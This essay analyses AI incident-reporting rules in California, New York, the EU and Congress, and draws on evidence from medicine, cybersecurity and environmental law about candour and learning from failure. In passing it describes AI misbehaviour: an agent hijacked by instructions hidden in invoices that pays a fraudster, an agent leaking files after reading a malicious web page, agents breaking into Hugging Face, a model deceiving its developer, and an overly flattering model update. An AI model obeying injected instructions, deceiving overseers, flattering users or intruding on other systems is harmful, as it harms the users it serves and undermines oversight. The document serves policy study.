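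A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, evades the control of its developer or user, or, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.

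New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The legislature adopted California's definition of a critical safety incident but shortened the reporting deadline from 15 days to 72 hours. The amended act (New York State Legislature, 2026) takes effect on 1 January 2027.

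Article 73 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring or in running a power grid, to report any "serious incident". The term covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Sidhu and colleagues note that this definition mainly covers harm that has already happened.

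Amendments that entered into force in July 2026 postponed the Act's high-risk rules, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The rules now apply from 2 December 2027, or from 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws already cover. Since those rules determine which systems count as high-risk, Article 73 probably has little practical effect before then.

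Since August 2025, Article 55 of the Act has separately required providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to report serious incidents and possible remedies to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". The Act presumes systemic risk for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Companies can sign a code of practice to help show that they comply. Signatories have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm.

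| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU, Article 73 | EU, general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Critical safety incident | Critical safety incident | Serious incident with a high-risk system | Serious incident with a systemic-risk model |
| Deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code |
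| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | National market surveillance authority | EU AI Office |
| Public access | No access to reports; yearly anonymised summary from 2027 | No access to reports; yearly anonymised summary from 2028 | No routine publication | No routine publication |
| Near misses | Only some deception of the developer | Only some deception of the developer | No | Not on their own |
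| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | Set by member states | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Duty to investigate | Only what the company's own safety framework promises | Only what the company's own safety framework promises | Yes, without delay | The code asks for an analysis of the cause |

The 24-hour reports in both American laws go to whichever authority can deal with the danger, such as the police.

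In both states, the duty to report applies to every frontier developer, but only those with annual revenue above $500 million face a fine for failing to report. For a company of that size, a $1 million fine is less than 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue. The small fine may not matter for a disaster that kills 50 people, because no company could hide it. The fine is weakest as a deterrent when a model deceives its developer, which is the one kind of incident that could give an early warning. Outsiders would probably never learn of the deception, and the company would find it embarrassing to admit.

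### An agent that pays a fraudster

Suppose a large AI company sells an agent that pays bills for small businesses. A fraudster hides instructions in some invoices, and over one weekend the agent sends him $30 million from 400 businesses in California, New York and Germany. The company notices on Monday and blocks the attack. Nobody is injured, but the businesses have already lost the money.

The company would not have to report this in California. Nobody stole the model's weights or suffered an injury, and the loss is far below $1 billion. The agent obeyed the wrong person, but it did not deceive the company.

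Even a loss of $2 billion might not count. A human clerk who fell for a forged invoice would not be guilty of theft, so the agent's conduct would not be equivalent to theft. The state would have to argue that the agent had evaded its user's control by following the fraudster's instructions, and show that the loss came from a single incident. Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem whether a recurring failure is one incident or many. The answer could decide whether the loss counts if a million customers each lost $2,000.

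The result would be the same in New York, which has a shorter deadline but uses the same definition, so nobody would have to report the event.

Article 73 would probably not apply in Germany even after 2027, because paying suppliers' bills is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses. But the company might have to report the German losses to the AI Office if its model counts as having systemic risk. It would need to decide whether the losses were "serious harm to property", or whether the fraudster's trick was a serious cybersecurity breach. Under the code of practice, it would have fifteen days to report the property harm or five days to report the breach.

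Now suppose an employee had stopped every payment before it left the bank. The weakness would be the same and just as useful for other companies to know about, but none of these rules would clearly require a report. California and New York would require one only if the agent had hidden the payments from the company's monitoring and this showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The company would be the first to judge whether it did.

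### Narrow triggers and too many reports

The fraud case is hypothetical, but California has already had a real one. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the state said the breach did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

OpenAI has since asked for a stronger law. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes the company as proposing that developers monitor models in training and testing for conduct that could breach another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. One would expect this from a company that wants its rivals to have the same obligation. But OpenAI asks for a duty to monitor in the quoted passage, which would help outsiders only if the law also required companies to report what they found.

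The trigger for reporting may be slow to change. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updates every year to the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, but not to the definition of a critical safety incident. New York's office can recommend changes to any part of its law, but its first yearly report is not due until 2028.

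The usual objection to a wider trigger is that companies would report everything to be safe, and the regulator would miss the important incidents. Suppose the regulator can investigate 200 reports a year. Under a narrow rule it receives 100 reports, of which 50 are important, and it investigates them all. Under a wide rule it receives 5,000, of which 250 are important. If it picked 200 of these at random, it would investigate only about 10 important ones, a fifth as many as under the narrow rule, despite receiving five times as many.

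Even crude sorting changes the result. If half of the reports the office chose to investigate were important, it would examine 100 important reports, twice as many as under the narrow rule. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues include the sorting of incident information among the choices California must make early. Sorting will be hard because, as Sidhu and colleagues find, AI has no standard way to classify incidents, which makes it difficult to compare serious cases across companies.

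Regulators could also ask for less detail about less serious events. A company might file a full report on each failure that caused real harm, and a quarterly count of near misses grouped by cause. The 400 fraudulent payments would then be one entry. There are so few frontier developers that the office could telephone a company whose numbers looked odd. New York can pay for more staff as reports increase, because its law charges the office's running costs to the large developers.

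Short deadlines create a different problem. A report filed within 72 hours can help the authorities contain the damage, but it will rarely explain the cause. Two months after the first Comet crash, engineers were still wrong about what had caused it. In both states, a company that learns more after its first report "may" file an amended one, so if it discovers the cause six weeks later, the reporting rule doesn't require it to tell anyone. The European code calls for further reports every four weeks until the incident is over, and a final one within 60 days of that.

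California's deadline starts when the company discovers the incident. New York's can start earlier, once the company knows enough to reasonably believe an incident has occurred, so a company can't gain time by delaying its formal conclusion. Neither deadline starts until the company notices something, although large developers must follow their own published procedures for identifying incidents.

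### Who reads the reports

Under SB 53, a report need only include the date, the reasons the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of the model. New York requires the same four things. A company could meet these requirements without explaining the cause, the repair or how another developer might check for the same weakness.

California's Office of Emergency Services must review every report from a developer. The office or the attorney general may pass reports to the governor, the legislature, other state agencies or the federal government. New York's office may share reports with other government bodies. Neither law requires anyone to tell the victims or other developers, and the public cannot obtain the reports through a records request. California's legislature justified this secrecy by saying that releasing the reports might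 threaten public safety or hamper the response to an incident.

Members of the public may also report incidents themselves, but officials don't have to read those reports.

The public will learn about incidents mainly from the yearly summaries, which must be anonymous and omit trade secrets. Because there are so few developers, removing everything that could identify them may leave very little. A summary that listed no incidents would show only that none had crossed a very high threshold.

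Confidentiality gives companies only partial protection. SB 53 exempts reports from public records requests but does not forbid their use in a lawsuit, and it expressly preserves existing rights and remedies. A plaintiff who knew enough to sue could ask the company for its copy in discovery. Companies therefore have a reason to keep the report's "short and plain statement" very short, which leaves less for others to learn from.

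Medical regulators collect reports of "adverse events", meaning harm that occurs when patients use a drug or device, after a product goes on sale. In a 2025 policy brief, *Adverse Event Reporting for AI*, Lindsey Gailmard, Drew Spence and Daniel Ho of Stanford University argue that governments could do the same for AI without large new agencies, by starting small and expanding the system as they learn what is useful. They also think reports could limit regulation, because legislators who can see where existing rules fail need not write new ones for everything else.

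This is a reasonable defence of a modest first version, and it fits California's approach of gathering evidence before deciding on stricter rules. But the state's office can improve the system only if it receives enough reports, and one incident in three years would give it little basis for redesigning the form. A modest first version would therefore work better with a few simple questions about many events than with a threshold that almost no events reach. The California policy report, which Gailmard helped to write, recommended combining compulsory reports from developers with voluntary ones from users, who may see harm that the developer does not.

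Medical reporting also depends on people analysing the reports and acting on them. We can look at whether this happens in other industries, including with the crash reports that American regulators require for automated vehicles.

### What an employee may disclose

A state that relies on companies to report their own failures needs a way to learn about those they conceal. SB 53 therefore bars frontier developers from punishing certain employees for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible colleague about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the law's safety and reporting rules. The employees need only have reasonable cause to believe what they disclose.

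These protections have some force. If an employee sues and shows that a disclosure contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed them anyway. An employee who wins can also recover legal fees. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel for disclosures, give the employee who made the disclosure monthly updates on any investigation, and share disclosures with directors and senior officers each quarter. An officer accused of wrongdoing does not receive the disclosure about it.

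SB 53's whistleblower protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A salesperson who heard about a hidden incident from a customer would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. SB 53 does not list disclosures to journalists as protected.

Whistleblowers can help enforce the reporting rule, but they can do little to expose failures it doesn't cover. Suppose a safety engineer at the company in the fraud example thinks other developers ought to know about the invoice trick, and tells the attorney general. The new protections would probably not apply, because the failure posed no catastrophic risk and the company broke no duty to report it. An engineer who knew of an unreported critical safety incident would be in a much stronger position.

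New York's act has no whistleblower section, so employees there must rely on the state's general employment law. In Congress, Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, has sponsored an AI Whistleblower Protection Act. It went to a House committee in May 2025. As of late November 2026, the committee had still not taken it up for amendment and a vote, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

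### Federal bills after the November elections

No general federal law in the United States requires AI developers to report incidents. By mid-September 2026, House committees had approved 11 AI bills, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

The broadest reporting proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte introduced in July 2026. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, was an original cosponsor. Its sponsors say it would require incident reports, independent audits and risk assessments, with heavier duties for larger developers (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). By November it had 11 cosponsors from both parties, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The original bill would also stop states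 from imposing new incident-reporting duties, so a weak federal rule could prevent states from adopting stronger ones.

After the elections, Trahan began to rewrite it. Her version would require reports of more kinds of incident and override only state laws weaker than the federal one. She published a summary on 19 November but had not released the text a week later. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a Politico report that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him.

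Two other House bills are narrower. One, introduced on 25 June, would require developers to report dangerous capabilities in their models, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). Such a rule could produce reports before anyone was harmed. The bill appears to be the AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced by Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. Moran also introduced the AI Kill Switch Act with Ted Lieu, a California Democrat. It would give companies 15 days to report certain incidents to the Department of Homeland Security, which could order them to slow or shut down a system. Its penalties reach $2 million a day, twice California's maximum for a violation. But the bill excludes incidents in structured testing, and Broadband Breakfast questions whether it would cover a breach like the one at Hugging Face that prompted it.

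Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat from Washington State, has proposed a framework with a much wider trigger. According to Crowell & Moring, developers would have to report promptly if they lost control of an agent, a critical safeguard failed, or a model showed dangerous cyber abilities. The fraud in the example might well count as a failed safeguard, whether or not the money left the bank.

Any of these bills not passed by 3 January 2027 will expire with the current Congress, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. They would normally need four Republican senators to bring a bill to a final vote. President Trump has resisted anything that might slow the industry, according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). If he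 vetoed a reporting bill and every member voted, Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and up to 31 House Republicans to override him.

A federal law could also change what the states receive. Both state laws allow officials to accept a federal reporting rule in place of their own if it is at least as strict. New York would still require companies to send it a copy of each report when they file it with the federal government. California's SB 53 has no such requirement, so a developer could comply by reporting only to the federal government.

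## Does fear of liability keep failures hidden?

The case for protecting reports depends on the factual claims that an honest account of a failure makes lawsuits and fines more likely or more expensive, and that people would give that account if nobody could use it against them. Either claim could be true without the other. A hospital might fear lawsuits that honesty would have prevented, and a company with complete legal protection might still keep quiet to preserve its reputation. Evidence comes from American hospitals, companies recovering from cyberattacks, and factories that broke pollution rules.

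### The patient safety privilege

Congress passed the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act in 2005 to encourage hospitals to study their own errors. The act set up patient safety organisations, which collect reports of errors and near misses from many hospitals, look for patterns and give advice. If a hospital prepares an analysis for one of these organisations and sends it in, a patient's lawyer generally can't obtain the analysis through discovery or show it to a jury.

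The privilege doesn't cover the patient's medical record or anything the hospital collects for another purpose. Suppose a pump's display misleads a nurse into giving a patient ten times the intended dose of a drug. The patient's lawyer can get the chart that shows the dose and question the nurse about it, but can't get the hospital's analysis of how the display misled the nurse. Supporters of protection want a similar division between facts and analysis for AI.

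Hospitals and patients have disputed which documents the privilege covers. Many states require hospitals to report serious errors to a regulator, and some hospitals have claimed the privilege for the same documents. Florida's Supreme Court ruled in 2017 that the privilege did not cover records that state law required. If courts treated AI the same way, a developer could protect its private analysis of a failure but not a report the law required it to file.

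Nobody has reliably measured how much the privilege increased candour. The health department's inspector general reported in 2019 that more than half of general hospitals worked with a patient safety organisation, and that most of those found the feedback useful. But that is the hospitals' own opinion, and it doesn't show what they would have hidden without the privilege. Congress also gave the privilege to the whole country at once, which left no unprotected hospitals for comparison, and most states already had a narrower privilege for doctors who review each other's work.

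Fear may not be the main reason hospital staff don't report harm. In 2012 the inspector general reported on a sample of hospital stays from 2008, shortly before the rules that put the privilege into practice took effect. Doctors had searched the patients' records for harm, and the hospitals' own reporting systems had captured only about 14 per cent of what the doctors found. Staff had not thought they needed to report most of the missing events, and a privilege would not change that. An AI company's engineers could just as easily dismiss an agent's odd behaviour as an ordinary bug.

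### Admitting errors in Michigan

From July 2001, without waiting for new legal protection, the University of Michigan Health System investigated every malpractice claim and, if it found an error, admitted fault and offered compensation. If it found no error, it explained its reasoning and was prepared to defend itself in court. By February 2003 it had made the programme part of its wider safety work.

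*Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation of a Medical Error Disclosure Program* (Kachalia, Kaufman and colleagues, 2010) compared 1,131 claims from before and after the disclosure program began, between July 1995 and September 2007.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| New claims per month, per 100,000 patient encounters | 7.03 | 4.52 |
| Lawsuits per month, per 100,000 patient encounters | 2.13 | 0.75 |
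| Other claims per month, per 100,000 patient encounters | 4.90 | 3.77 |
| Median time to resolve a claim | 1.36 years | 0.95 years |
| Share of closed claims that led to compensation | 50.5 per cent | 42.8 per cent |

The fall in lawsuits is too large to be due to chance, though the fall in claims that never became lawsuits could be. Liability costs also fell by 59 per cent as a share of the system's revenue.

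The study had no control group, so the programme may not have caused all of the improvement. Michigan had reformed its malpractice law in 1994, capping some damages and requiring patients to give six months' notice before suing, and claims were falling across the state in the later years of the study. The health system's actuaries had predicted a steady rate of claims, and the actual rate was more than 25 per cent lower. But a forecast is a weaker basis for comparison than a similar hospital that kept its old policy. Several of the researchers also worked for the health system, one in its risk management department.

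The results are still evidence against the fear that admitting errors must lead to a surge in claims, but they are less reassuring about whether patients received what they were owed. Paid claims fell from about 53 a year to 32. Kachalia and colleagues suggest that there may have been fewer injuries, or that an honest explanation satisfied some patients, but they also acknowledge the concern that the hospitals did not disclose every error.

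The evidence on whether staff spoke up is a count of internal incident reports. Staff and others filed 2,660 reports in the 2001 financial year and 15,650 in 2008, even though a report could now lead the hospital to admit a mistake to a patient. But reports were already increasing before then, from 360 in 1998 to 2,622 in 2000. The count also includes minor concerns, so the increase doesn't necessarily mean that staff admitted serious mistakes more often.

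Staff also had some personal protection because the health system usually settled in its own name, so individual doctors rarely appeared in the national database of malpractice payments. Employees could speak up while their employer paid. An AI company could offer its engineers the same arrangement without any change in the law.

An AI company is less likely than a hospital to save money by being candid, because patients with a bad outcome often suspect an error already, while people harmed by an AI system may not. Suppose each lawsuit costs a company 200 and a prompt offer of compensation costs 100. If 60 per cent of victims would otherwise sue, silence costs an average of 120 per victim, so the offer is cheaper. If only 5 per cent would ever learn that an AI system had hurt them, and all of those sued, silence would cost an average of 10 per victim, a tenth as much as the offer.

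A single admission could also cost a developer far more. A surgeon's mistake usually injures one patient, but a fault in a model might injure thousands of users, who could all rely on the same admission. Michigan's experience therefore applies best to AI failures where the victims are few and already know what happened to them.

### Apologies without an offer

Many American states tried to encourage candour by keeping doctors' apologies out of later malpractice trials. *"Sorry" Is Never Enough* counted 39 states, plus the District of Columbia, that had passed such laws. Legislators assumed that patients who received an apology would be less likely to sue and more willing to settle. Most of these laws protect only expressions of sympathy, so they cover "I'm sorry you are in pain" but may not cover "I gave you the wrong drug".

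McMichael, Van Horn and Viscusi (2019) tested that assumption with records from a large malpractice insurer. The insurer covered 90 per cent of the providers in one medical specialty, which included both surgeons and non-surgeons (Commins 2019). For surgeons, apology laws made no difference to the number of claims or the share that ended up in court. For non-surgeons, the laws increased both the chance of a lawsuit and the average payment. In a separate article, McMichael (2019) concluded that states should look to other policies.

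The researchers think the result for non-surgeons fits cases where the doctor knows more than the patient. An apology may be the patient's first sign that something went wrong. The law keeps the jury from hearing about the apology, but the patient can still hire a lawyer to look for other evidence. Someone who wakes from surgery with an unexpected injury needs less prompting, which may be why the results for surgeons were different.

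The evidence from Michigan and from the apology laws can be reconciled, because Michigan's hospitals offered money with their admissions, while an apology law requires no offer. A patient who learns of an error and receives nothing has a reason to sue. Kachalia and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to hospitals that disclose errors without offering compensation.

Neither study shows how much legal protection increases candour. An insurer's records cover claims but not conversations, so they can't show whether doctors apologised more often after the laws passed. The apology study suggests that some fear of private lawsuits is realistic when the victim knows little. Victims of AI failures are often in that position, which gives developers a reason to stay silent that protecting apologies would not remove. But the doctors were individuals speaking to patients they knew, while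 a developer's public statement would go through lawyers first.

### Breach investigations that leave no report

A company recovering from a cyberattack is a closer match for an AI developer. The evidence is digital, the company holds most of it, and customers and regulators may want to see it. For *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023) conducted 69 interviews between 2020 and 2022 with people who respond to these attacks, including 23 lawyers as well as technical investigators, insurers and regulators.

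Lawyers took charge of these investigations partly because of insurance. Early reported breaches often involved stolen personal data, and lawsuits were among the largest costs, so insurers wanted a lawyer involved from the start. They continued to want this for ransomware attacks, where lawsuits were less common. One investigator said that many of the emergency phone numbers on cyber insurance policies go straight to a law firm. The law firm typically helps choose the technical investigators and signs the contract with them, because work done to help a lawyer give advice, or to prepare for a lawsuit, may be privileged.

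Courts have not always accepted this arrangement. In 2020 a federal court made the bank Capital One hand over its investigators' report on a large breach, and in 2021 another court made a similar order against Rutter's, a convenience store chain. Many lawyers responded by having no report written. One found it easier to tell an opponent, "I'm sorry, we don't have one." Another said he had written reports about 75 per cent of the time before the Capital One ruling, and went without one at least that often afterwards.

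None of the 23 lawyers always encouraged investigators to write a final report, and about half told them not to as standard practice. One investigator estimated that lawyers asked for a formal report in fewer than 5 per cent of cases, because it would have to record all the mistakes. Advice on how to prevent the next attack was also often left out. If investigators recommended nine improvements and the company made only three, a later victim could argue that one of the other six would have stopped the next breach.

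Companies lost useful knowledge as a result. Investigators said that spoken advice was lost when employees left, and that technical staff found it harder to get funding for improvements without a written recommendation. Some lawyers asked the employees who knew the network best to leave a call once they had answered a question, to strengthen the claim that the discussion was legal advice. Reports were also more likely to exist for attacks on well-defended companies, so the worst failures, from which people could learn the most, were the least likely to be documented.

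Outsiders learned even less. Insurers almost never received the investigators' written findings, although they often paid for the work and could have used the findings to advise other customers. An insurance broker described lawyers who showed insurers slides but refused to let them take photographs. One state insurance regulator could usually get information from insurers that had suffered a breach, because it could threaten to revoke their licences. But many lawyers thought it was not worth complying with requests from the Federal Trade Commission, because they considered it either too understaffed to bring a case or likely to punish a company however much it cooperated.

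The strongest evidence that fear of lawsuits suppresses information comes from lawyers who said they changed what they allowed people to write after courts weakened the legal protection for written reports. They named the rulings as the reason. One lawyer asked for a full report only when the attackers had taken no personal information whose theft the company had to disclose, because then nobody was likely to see the report.

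Schwarcz and colleagues acknowledge that their interviews can't show how common these practices are or prove what caused them. Some interviewees suspected specialist law firms of exaggerating the importance of privilege to keep control of the work. The existing privilege also caused some of the damage, because companies had to put lawyers between the investigators and their own staff to have a chance of using it, and then avoided sharing the findings in case they lost it.

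Fear of liability had less effect before a breach. Courts rarely treat routine security tests as privileged, but most interviewees thought companies would still run them because the benefits greatly outweighed the legal risk. Lawyers toned down some of the results, however. An AI company might likewise keep testing its models without privilege but describe the results more vaguely.

Payment card companies require a certified investigator to examine breaches involving card data and share the findings with them. After its 2013 breach, the retailer Target accepted that customers suing it could see this investigation, while a separate one supervised by its lawyers remained privileged. A compulsory investigation can therefore produce a written account even when the company expects a lawsuit, though the company may save its frankest discussion for the privileged investigation.

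Schwarcz and colleagues propose a legal privilege that would cover a company's response to a breach whether or not a lawyer was involved. A company could share a report with an insurer or regulator without losing the privilege. In return, companies would have to disclose more about serious breaches. The most ambitious version of the proposal would require logs and other evidence to be collected separately from the company's own investigation and given to plaintiffs in discovery.

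Evidence about an AI failure would have to include more than a chatbot conversation. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, recommend that companies keep records of an agent's activity, documents describing how the system works, and information about the tools it used. Suppose an agent sends private files to a stranger after reading malicious instructions on a web page. The activity log could show which page the instructions came from, and the system documents could show whether the developer had tried to filter out such instructions.

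Logs alone may not be enough to explain a fault that began in training. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model too flattering. According to Ezell and colleagues, the cause was not obvious even to OpenAI, which suggested that several changes might have looked good individually but worked badly together. An outsider would have struggled to discover this without the company's analysis. OpenAI published that analysis without any legal privilege to protect it, so fear of liability doesn't always prevent disclosure. But users had already noticed the flattery, so the company had little to gain from silence. It would be stronger evidence if developers regularly published accounts of failures that nobody else had discovered.

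The cybersecurity findings probably apply well to a frontier developer's written analysis of a failure, because the developer would face similar lawsuits and could hire the same law firms. They are weaker evidence of whether the developer would hide the failure altogether, because many of the companies in the interviews had to disclose that personal data had been stolen. Their lawyers mainly controlled how much anyone learned about the cause.

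### Factories that reported themselves

Environmental law offers better evidence of how companies respond when a regulator reduces their fines. In 1995 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) adopted a policy of leniency towards companies that found, disclosed and corrected their own violations. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004) explains that the policy reduces the part of a fine that reflects the seriousness of the violation, but not the part meant to take away what the company gained from it.

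Suppose a factory saves $300,000 by installing a filter late, and the EPA would normally fine it that amount plus $200,000 for the seriousness of the violation. If the factory reports itself and meets the EPA's conditions, the EPA can waive the $200,000 but still collect the $300,000. The factory therefore can't profit from breaking the rule and then confessing. An AI regulator could do the same with a company that saved money by skipping a safety test, if the regulator could work out how much the company had saved.

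Some states went further and kept documents from regular environmental audits out of discovery and court. Others considered immunity for companies that reported and corrected their violations. *Coerced Confessions* (Toffel, 2008) used data from the EPA's programme and found that facilities were more likely to disclose violations if they had recently faced enforcement, or if they had immunity from prosecution for the violations they disclosed.

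This supports both parts of the self-reporting model, in which leniency attracts reports only if silence is risky. It is also the most direct sign in any of these fields that legal protection increases disclosure. But it doesn't show that the extra disclosures were important. Many reports under the EPA's policy have concerned paperwork, such as a missing form about stored chemicals, and a company may be willing to report that but still hide a leak.

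Toffel and Short (2011) found in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* that companies that disclosed violations and committed to policing themselves tended to improve their regulatory compliance and environmental performance. They also found that regulators treated a disclosure as a sign of a well-run company and moved their enforcement effort elsewhere.

In an earlier version of the research, from 2008, Toffel and Short found that facilities which committed to policing themselves had fewer abnormal events that released toxic pollution. They found this improvement among facilities with good compliance records, but not among those with worse ones. A regulator that relaxed its scrutiny of every company that confessed would have relaxed it for some of the companies it most needed to watch. Companies also chose whether to take part, so some of those that improved might have planned to improve anyway.

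The environmental evidence concerns companies and regulators, so it is relevant to waiving an AI developer's fines but has little bearing on private lawsuits. The EPA could also inspect a factory and compare its record over many years, while the American reporting rules for frontier developers are too new to have produced such a record. Until they do, an AI regulator would have trouble telling whether a company that reports its own failures is careful or is careless and reports them to avoid fines.

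### What would settle the question

A convincing test would need a list of failures that doesn't depend on the companies' reports. The inspector general's reviewers made such a list by searching hospital records for harm. Independent investigators could do the same with a random sample of AI agents' logs, then check which failures the company had noticed, analysed in writing and reported. This would distinguish failures that the company kept quiet about out of fear from those it didn't know about.

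A government could run an experiment with businesses that use AI agents, because there are thousands of them and too few frontier developers for a good test. It could randomly assign volunteers to three groups. The first would remain under ordinary law, the second would pay no fines for failures it reported, and the third would also have legal privilege for its written analysis. All three would have to keep the same logs and give victims the same facts.

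Suppose that in each group, investigators found 100 failures that the companies had also noticed. If companies reported 20 under ordinary law, 25 without fines, and 60 without fines and with the privilege, fear of lawsuits would explain much of the silence. If they reported about 20 in every group, the cause would be something else, perhaps fear of losing customers, and a privilege would be a poor remedy. Frontier developers might still behave differently from these companies, because one bad lawsuit could cost them far more.

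The 2020 Capital One ruling makes an easier test possible. Researchers with access to insurers' and investigators' files could compare breaches in which attackers stole personal data, where lawsuits were likely, with breaches in which no personal data was stolen. If written reports became much rarer after the ruling only in the first group, fear of lawsuits would be the likely cause. The researchers could then check whether companies without a report suffered the same kind of breach again more often than similar companies with one.

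## Do reported failures lead to repairs?

Even a completely candid report prevents nothing unless someone acts on it. Someone has to notice the failure, work out why it happened, and identify who can fix it. Then that person or organization has to make the repair and check that it works, and others with the same weakness need to hear about it. United Airlines warned only its own pilots about the mountain near Dulles, so the warning didn't help the passengers on the TWA flight.

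Petroski and Wildavsky argued that people learn from their errors, and management researchers have since tried to measure how much organisations learn from theirs. The researchers' results conflict, partly because it is hard to tell learning from luck.

### What airlines learn from accidents

In *Learning from Complexity*, Haunschild and Sullivan (2002) followed 310 American airlines from 1983 to 1997. The airlines had 1,346 accidents and incidents in that time. In American aviation, an "incident" is a less serious event that affected safety or could have, so the count includes near misses. They treated a later fall in an airline's rate of accidents and incidents per 100,000 departures as a sign of learning, after adjusting for the airline's size, age and profits and the severity of its past events.

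They were most interested in whether airlines learn more from failures with mixed causes. They sorted causes into 23 categories and scored how varied each airline's causes were. If p is the share of causes in a category, the score is the sum of −p ln p over the categories. An accident with two mechanical faults and one pilot error scores 0.64, while one with a mechanical fault, a pilot error and a maintenance error scores 1.10.

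Airlines whose failures had more varied causes later had fewer failures. An increase of one standard deviation (a typical difference between airlines) in the variety of causes within single failures was associated with 0.88 fewer failures per 100,000 departures, about a fifth of the average rate of 4.07. The same increase in variety across several failures was associated with 1.66 fewer. The number of recent failures mattered much less, with each one lowering the later rate by only about 0.04.

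One airline executive gave the example of two accidents his airline had within a year. In the first, a pilot took off without de-icing the aircraft. In the second, mechanics forgot to refit the covers on two engines, which lost their oil in flight. The airline could have just blamed the pilot and the mechanics. But because the accidents looked so different, it searched for something they had in common, and found that its staff were rushing to keep flights on time.

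Investigators also tend to find more kinds of causes when they are thorough, so some of the benefit may come from the investigation rather than the accidents. The benefit went mainly to airlines that flew few types of aircraft. Those with mixed fleets seemed to learn more from other airlines and from general improvements in technology, perhaps because they already had more information than they could use. A frontier AI developer sells a few models for a very wide range of purposes, so it is unclear which kind of airline it resembles.

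Airlines don't always learn from each other, either. Haunschild and Sullivan note that British Airways recommended changes to Concorde's water deflector in 1995, and that Air France had not made them when one of its Concordes crashed in 2000.

### Whose failures, and how large

Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai (2010) studied how the past successes and failures of organisations that launch rockets into orbit affected their later launches. Failures improved later performance more than successes did, and organisations forgot the lessons of success sooner. The size of a failure also affected how much organisations learned from it.

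Two space shuttle launches illustrate how the size of a failure might affect whether it leads to repairs. In October 2002, insulating foam broke off the fuel tank of the shuttle Atlantis during launch and hit one of its booster rockets. The mission succeeded, and NASA kept flying. In January 2003, foam from the same part of the tank hit the wing of the Columbia, which broke up on its return to Earth, killing all seven astronauts. NASA then grounded the shuttles for more than two years, and investigators made 29 recommendations. NASA could have learned much the same lesson from the Atlantis strike, which did little harm. Morgan's *Learning From Failed Attempts* reports that Madsen recommends looking for lessons in smaller, less damaging mistakes, although organisations seem to find this difficult.

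Individuals may behave differently. In *Learning from My Success and from Others' Failure* (2013), KC, Staats and Gino studied ten years of records covering more than 6,500 operations by 71 heart surgeons who were learning a new technique. The surgeons learned more from their own successes than from their own failures, but more from their colleagues' failures than from their colleagues' successes. One explanation is that people blame their own failures on bad luck or a very sick patient, but are less willing to excuse other people's failures that way.

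In *Not Learning From Failure* (2019), Lauren Eskreis-Winkler and Ayelet Fishbach reported a similar finding from five experiments with 1,674 people. Participants answered questions with two possible answers and then learned whether they had been right, so either result told them the correct answer. Yet those who had answered wrongly did worse on a later test of the same material, even when the experimenters paid for correct answers. The difference disappeared when people watched somebody else succeed or fail. Eskreis-Winkler and Fishbach concluded that people stop paying attention when they fail because failure hurts their self-regard.

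The findings on quizzes and rocket launches may differ because the settings are so different. University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010) describes launch failures as high profile and hard to conceal. An organisation that has just lost a rocket in public cannot easily ignore the failure, and it can give the investigation to people who did not design the part that broke. A surgeon or a quiz player can move on to the next patient or question. If this is right, the engineers who trained a model are poor judges of why it failed, and a developer may learn more from a rival's failure report than the rival does. AI failures are also much easier to conceal than a failed launch.

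### Telling learning from luck

*The Empirics of Learning from Failure* shows that the usual statistical method can find learning in random data, which is a serious problem for several of these studies. The method counts an organisation's successes and failures to date and tests whether those totals predict what happens next.

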